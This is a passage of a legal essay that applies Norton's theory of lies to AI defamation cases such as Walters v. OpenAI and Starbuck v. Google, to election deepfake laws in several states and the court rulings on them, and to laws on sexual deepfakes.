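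The definition works well when a person uses AI to lie. Suppose a candidate knows that a rival has no criminal conviction, asks a chatbot to write a realistic news report of one, and publishes the report as genuine. The candidate has lied, and using software doesn't change that. If the candidate instead asked the chatbot about the rival's record and believed a false answer, publishing it would be a mistake rather than a lie. If the candidate seriously doubted the answer but published it without checking, that would be a lie according to scholars who include reckless falsehoods, but not under Norton's narrower definition.

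A company that knows its chatbot sometimes invents facts about people is a harder case. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Because Walters was a public figure, *New York Times v. Sullivan* required him to prove "actual malice", meaning a knowing or reckless falsehood. As Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, he had not even shown negligence. The journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the story. Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the court refused to hold a developer automatically liable for everything its model makes up.

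OpenAI knew that ChatGPT made mistakes, but there was no evidence that anyone there knew it would probably make this one. That distinction fits Norton's definition of a lie. Knowing that some of its books contain errors does not make a publisher a liar about each error.

In *Starbuck v. Google*, Google had allegedly received specific warnings. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained publicly in December 2023 that Google's Bard chatbot was producing falsehoods about him, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He says he also sent two written notices that reached Google's legal department, on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His suit is over 22 later outputs, the first dated 14 August. They included invented accusations of rape, a made-up criminal record, and an accusation that he had falsely claimed military service, which is close to what Alvarez actually did.

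In July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google did not contend that the outputs were true, and for this motion it assumed that AI output can be defamatory. Adams had not seen the two notices, but at this stage Starbuck only had to show that his claim was possible. The notices might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the chatbot, who might then have done nothing. Starbuck must eventually prove that those people acted with actual malice. Volokh wrote in *Reason* when Starbuck sued that the relevant knowledge is the company's, not the AI's.

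Starbuck also relies on a statement the chatbot allegedly produced, which said that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage the political opponents of Google's executives. Google replied that manipulative prompts had produced the statement. Adams would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence, but it seems weak on its own, since the chatbot could have made it up, just as it can make up a criminal record. If documents or testimony showed that engineers had built the system to defame Starbuck, those engineers would resemble the candidate who uses AI to write a false report, and Norton's definition would easily cover them.

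The notices might prove that Google knew the outputs were false, but Norton's definition of a lie also requires an intention that the listener believe the falsehood. Google may want people to trust its chatbot in general without wanting anyone to believe that Starbuck is a criminal. If it knew about the outputs and left them uncorrected, it may have acted badly without lying in Norton's sense. Defamation law, which Starbuck is using, is broader than Norton's definition. It could hold Google liable without expanding the meaning of "lie", because actual malice requires knowledge of falsity or disregard for the truth, not a wish to deceive.

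An error that nobody foresaw is a falsehood but not a lie. People who are not public figures can often win a defamation suit by proving negligence, so a company may still have to pay if it failed to take reasonable care. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google over an AI search summary that it says falsely reported a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general. In a letter accompanying its complaint, Wolf River claimed $24.7 million in damage from 2024. A federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026 without deciding whether the summary was defamatory. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of such disputes, had found no state court ruling on that question by mid-November.

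Norton's listener-centred work suggests another way to deal with unforeseen errors. If the government can require professionals to give accurate advice, it might also be able to require a company that sells a medical or legal chatbot to test the system and correct known faults, without treating the company as a liar. The comparison is weaker for a general chatbot that answers questions about politics and history, because a duty of accuracy there would again let officials decide what is true.

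### When the government is the liar

Officials can use the same tools, but the constitutional analysis changes because the government has no free speech rights. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Norton argues that a government lie violates the Constitution when it deprives someone of a constitutional right as effectively as government action would. For example, a police officer who falsely claims to have a search warrant may trick a resident into allowing a search. Prosecutors have used fake subpoenas to frighten witnesses into coming forward.

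Official lies can also violate the First Amendment by silencing critics. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Mississippi State Sovereignty Commission spread false accusations about civil rights workers to their employers, friends, families and neighbours, hoping to stop them from advocating desegregation.

The reasoning in Norton's essay seems to apply to synthetic images, though the essay does not discuss them. A police officer who showed a resident an AI-generated warrant would interfere with the same right as one who lied aloud about having a warrant. If officials sent an employer a fabricated video of a critic committing a crime, and the employer dismissed the critic, the case would resemble Mississippi's campaign. The technology might make the lie more convincing, but the critic would still have to connect the lie to the loss of a right.

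That connection is much harder to prove when officials deceive the public at large. If a government published a synthetic video of a successful military operation to hide a failure, it might mislead millions of people about the war, but no individual could easily show that the video had taken away a particular right. Norton warns that the most catastrophic government lies may be the hardest to remedy in court, and she looks to legislative oversight, the press, whistleblower protections and voters.

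Legislatures can also ban particular official lies. Illinois, for example, prohibits police from lying about having incriminating evidence when they interrogate minors. A similar law could forbid officials to present AI-generated images as genuine evidence. A private speaker might challenge a ban on synthetic images under *Alvarez*, but a government agency could not claim a First Amendment right to deceive the public.

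## How do election deepfake laws fare under Norton's analysis and in court?

Private speakers have used *Alvarez* to challenge laws against political deepfakes. A deepfake is an image, recording or video, made or altered with software, in which a person appears to say or do something they never said or did. More than half of the states have passed such laws, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen cited in The Washington Times (2026).

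In her 2022 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Norton gives deepfakes one sentence and a footnote. She lists them among lies about the source of speech. Because these lies can predictably change what listeners do, she argues, courts have less reason to distrust laws against them. She makes the same point about candidates who invent endorsements, citing a 2017 case in which a Minnesota court upheld a fine on a candidate who had falsely claimed a Republican Party committee's support. The essay does not assess any deepfake law, so any conclusion about how a particular statute fares under her analysis is an inference.

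### Three state laws

Colorado's *House Bill 24-1147* took effect in July 2024 and is mainly a labelling law. Anyone who distributes a deepfake of a candidate near an election must say clearly that it is edited and only appears authentic.

California's AB 2839 bans some deepfakes outright and exempts only a few kinds, such as satire, if they are labeled, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

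In 2023, Minnesota made it a crime to distribute certain deepfakes before an election. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces the law's wording as a federal appeals court quoted it.

| | Colorado | California | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is depicted | Candidates and current officeholders | Candidates, elected officials and election officials; also voting equipment | Any individual, without that person's consent |
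| Mental state | Knows, or recklessly disregards, that the event did not happen | Acts knowingly and with malice | Knows or reasonably should know it is a deepfake, and intends to injure a candidate or influence an election |
| Harm | No separate requirement | Likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or falsely undermine confidence in a result | No separate requirement |
| Period | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election | 120 days before an election and, except for fakes of candidates, 60 days after | 90 days before an election; later also 90 days before a party's nominating convention and during absentee voting |
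| Satire | Exempt | Exempt only with a label | No express exemption |
| Enforcement | Anyone may complain to the secretary of state; depicted candidates may sue | The government or any recipient may sue | Criminal prosecution; guilty state and local candidates lose their nomination or office |

### Applying Norton's questions

Norton treats officials' wish to protect themselves as a reason for distrust. Laws about speech on candidates raise this concern because the legislators who write them are usually candidates too. California's law gives the most cause for suspicion. In July 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, responded to a video mocking Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate, by writing that manipulating a voice in such an advertisement "should be illegal". He signed AB 2839 less than two months later. The law covers a fake of a candidate only if it is likely to harm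 that candidate. It would not cover a fake video of a candidate rescuing a child from a flood, even though that video could win votes just as dishonestly.

Minnesota's ban covers flattering fakes, but not if the person depicted consents, so a candidate could release a fake that makes her look heroic. That rule protects candidates from impersonation better than it protects voters from deception. Colorado's law is more even-handed because it requires a label on both flattering and damaging fakes, whether or not the candidate approves. However, its legislators extended the protection to current officeholders, including themselves.

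California's law also gave wide discretion to whoever enforced it. A judge would have to predict whether a video would harm someone's "electoral prospects", and anyone who received the video could bring the case. Minnesota prosecutors must prove an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, but most people who post about a candidate hope to influence an election. Colorado's officials have a narrower job, which is mainly to decide whether the candidate really said the words and whether the label was adequate. But they must also decide what counts as satire, and the secretary of state, who receives the complaints, is an elected politician.

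Colorado's law does less well on Norton's requirement of something more than falsity, because it has no separate harm element. It would cover an unlabelled fake in which a candidate gets the name of a local football team wrong. Its defenders could reply that deceiving voters about who is speaking, just before they vote, is itself likely to change what they do. That argument is persuasive for a fake confession to bribery but weak for the football example. Colorado could fix most of this problem by requiring that the fake be material, as Breyer suggested for lies about medals.

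Colorado's mental-state requirement fits Norton's 2022 essay, in which she counts both knowing and reckless falsehoods as lies. Minnesota's 2023 wording goes further because it also covers a person who "reasonably should know" that a video is fake, and that person may be careless but honest. Neither state requires proof that the speaker meant to deceive, so a joke that looks real could fall within Minnesota's law without being a lie in Norton's sense.

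Requiring labels on deepfakes suits Norton's concern for listeners, who may have no other way to tell that a realistic recording is fake. Her argument for disclosing that a message comes from a machine is similar. But Colorado's rules are demanding. The label must be at least as large as any other text on the screen, and the file's metadata (information stored with it) must identify the software used and the time of creation. Someone who reposts another person's fake may be unable to find out those details, and so could break the law even with an honest label.

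### The California and Hawaii rulings

Christopher Kohls, who posts political humour as "Mr Reagan", made the video that Newsom objected to. He labelled it a parody in the title and used a cloned voice to make Harris appear to call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed AB 2839. On 2 October 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked all but a minor part of the law while the case continued.

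California argued that AB 2839 was consistent with *Alvarez* because it punished knowing falsehoods that caused a recognised harm to the integrity of elections. Mendez replied that the harms mentioned in *Alvarez* were ones the law already dealt with, such as invasion of privacy, lying to officials and impersonating an officer. This reading is narrow, because Kennedy offered those harms only as examples. Mendez also quoted Breyer and Alito on the danger of letting the state decide what is true in politics, and relied on *Sullivan* for the principle that even deliberate lies about the government are protected. That principle fits poorly with a fake video of a named candidate, because *Sullivan* still allows the candidate to sue over a knowing libel.

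In August 2025 the district court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) permanently barred California from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee, and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert. Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections and that deepfakes threatened that interest. But the law failed strict scrutiny because California had not shown that less restrictive measures would be inadequate. It could have relied on defamation law, paid for public education, or banned only false statements about matters such as the time and place of voting. Mendez also found the law too vague. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video.

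Norton's approach would probably lead to the same result. The law favoured candidates' interests, depended on guesses about electoral prospects and let almost anyone sue. Kohls's video also reached a huge audience, including the governor of California, so its critics had ample opportunity to respond.

But Norton's reasoning would differ from Mendez's on what counts as harm. California argued that lies meant to manipulate voters into changing their behaviour cause a recognised harm, and Mendez answered that an intent to "deceive and manipulate" is not enough under *Alvarez*. Norton treats an intent to change what listeners do as the element beyond falsity that all nine justices accepted in laws against impersonating officials. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported California, compared AB 2839 to those laws but conceded that it "sweeps more broadly", though the comparison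 might have worked for a narrower statute.

Mendez also gave California's choices little deference because the First Amendment is premised on "mistrust of governmental power", a phrase he took from *Citizens United*. Norton wants judges to explain why a particular government deserves mistrust. Mendez had good explanations available, including the lawyer's answer at the hearing, so he did not need a general presumption of mistrust.

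The labeling requirement for satire also failed. The label had to match the largest text in the video and stay on screen throughout, so it would have covered the whole frame of Kohls's video. Mendez wrote that a compulsory label on parody "would kill the joke". Colorado has the same text-size rule but exempts satire, so Mendez's objection about parody has less force there, though a court could still find the label too large for other videos.

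Mendez (2025) also permanently barred California from enforcing AB 2655, a companion law for online platforms, against X and the video site Rumble. Legal Newsline reported that he did not decide the First Amendment arguments in that dispute.

On 30 January, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down a similar law, Act 191, in its *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Act banned recklessly distributing deceptive media in disregard of the *risk* that it would harm a candidate or change how people voted. Judge Shanlyn Park drew on *Alvarez* to contrast the Act with fraud and defamation laws, which typically require actual or tangible harm, and found the risk too speculative. The state's lawyer had conceded that the Act could apply to a private message seen by one person. Park also expected one-sided enforcement, because a candidate would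 be unlikely to sue over a fake that won them votes. Norton's questions about discretion and self-interest lead to the same objections.

One of the plaintiffs, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI-generated image of President Donald Trump endorsing Hawaii's governor, Josh Green, whom she opposed. Norton's remarks on endorsements do not necessarily count against O'Brien. The candidate in the Minnesota case wanted voters to believe the false endorsement and support her, while O'Brien presented her image as satire. O'Brien would not be lying if she did not expect anyone to believe the image, but she would be if she circulated it as real news to turn Democrats against Green.

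Park's treatment of counterspeech is easier to criticise. The state's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for rebuttals to work, while the plaintiffs' expert cited studies in which crowdsourced fact-checking reduced the spread of misinformation. Park acknowledged the conflict but found that counterspeech appeared to be a viable alternative. This resembles the habit that Norton and Hans criticise, although strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state. Park had firmer evidence on public education. Even the state's expert agreed that better media literacy helps people recognise deepfakes, and objected mainly to the cost.

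Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the decision as an important victory for satire. In September 2026 another federal judge, Susan Watters in Montana, ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking a new election deepfake law, according to Hansen, in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

### Minnesota's law remains in force

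Kohls also sued in Minnesota, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted Musk's copy of the Harris video without saying it was a parody. No court has ruled on the First Amendment question in the case. In January 2025 a district judge refused to block the law while the suit went on, and in February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit agreed.

The appeals court found that Kohls had no standing, meaning no legal injury that entitled him to sue. The statute covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and the court reasoned that a video labelled as parody does not qualify. Franson did have standing because her post carried no label, but she had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction and had also voted for the law. The court decided the appeal on these grounds, so it did not need to apply *Alvarez*.

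The ruling on Kohls brings the statute closer to Norton's definition of a lie, because someone who openly labels a parody is not trying to make people believe it. But the lawyers for both plaintiffs, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), objected that the word "parody" appeared only in the video's title. As the Harris video showed, a title can disappear when someone else shares the file. The judges in California and Hawaii were also less confident that audiences recognise satire, because people had mistaken the plaintiffs' jokes for real news. In Minnesota, an openly satirical creator may therefore be safe even though a follower who shares the same joke risks prosecution.

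The courts also required different amounts of evidence of a chilling effect. The Eighth Circuit wanted proof that the law had discouraged people from sharing Kohls's work, and noted that users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times. Park accepted O'Brien's own statement that she would stay silent to avoid liability. Kohls, however, was predicting what strangers would do, whereas O'Brien was describing her own plans.

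The Eighth Circuit later refused to rehear the case, which is now on hold for possible coordination with a separate suit by X, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). X had argued that Minnesota's law conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for much of what their users post. A judge dismissed that claim in December 2025 because X lacked standing, according to FindLaw. She did not address the First Amendment, as MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* noted. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, has since asked the court to dismiss X's amended complaint, arguing that X faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

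### How much harm do political deepfakes do?

California's best example of harm was a set of automated calls to New Hampshire voters before that state's 2024 presidential primary, in which a voice that sounded like Biden's urged them not to go to the polls. Under Norton's analysis, the calls were much more dangerous than Kohls's video. They were meant seriously, they used a false identity to stop people from voting, and each voter heard them privately on the phone, where nobody else could rebut them.

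The evidence about political deepfakes in general is weaker. The states' experts cited research in which deepfakes left viewers confused and less trusting of news, and argued that confusion might keep some people from voting. The plaintiffs' expert in Hawaii replied that written misinformation can be just as convincing and spread just as fast. Park found no sign that Hawaii's legislators had considered an actual case of a deepfake affecting an election, and no research in the record clearly supporting their claim that deepfakes lead to violence. The researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued in July 2025 that people had overestimated AI's effect on the 2024 elections.

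These doubts matter most for laws like California's, which covered damage to public confidence. They matter less for the New Hampshire calls, because a state that can show a fake was likely to keep individual people from voting does not need to show that it changed the election result.

The free speech group FIRE argues that existing law is enough to handle political deepfakes, and the scholars Daxton Stewart and Jeremy Littau favour strong protection for false political speech. Hawaii's experience partly supports them. The state already banned knowingly false information about the time, date, place or means of voting, and it conceded that defamation law covered much of what Act 191 restricted. But a defamation suit is unlikely to finish before election day, and a cloned-voice message telling people to stay at home might escape a ban on false voting information if it is false only about who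 is speaking. Norton's category of lies about the source of speech covers such a message, and a legislature could address it with a narrow ban on knowingly impersonating a candidate or election official to keep people from voting.

### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes harm an identifiable person, so courts do not have to infer the harm from public opinion or election results. The federal Take It Down Act, enacted in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended to cause harm or caused it, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

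The Act therefore contains the kind of harm requirement that Colorado's election law lacks. Kennedy also named invasion of privacy in *Alvarez* as a legally recognised harm. But the main harm of sexual deepfakes does not depend on deception, because the victim would still be humiliated if the image were labelled "fake". A clear label on a political deepfake removes most of the reason to punish it, so Norton's work on lies is a more direct guide to fake campaign videos than to sexual deepfakes.

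Minnesota has gone further by prohibiting websites and software developers from letting users create realistic fake nude images of identifiable people. Legislators passed the law 197 to one in May 2026, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts free speech. A district judge twice refused to block the law, but on 2 October the Eighth Circuit put it on hold while the suit continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

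Norton's concern about self-interest has little force here, because the law gives politicians no special protection from criticism. The law is harder to defend because it applies to companies that provide the tools, even if nobody publishes the resulting image. The state must therefore justify restricting software as well as punishing the people who misuse it.
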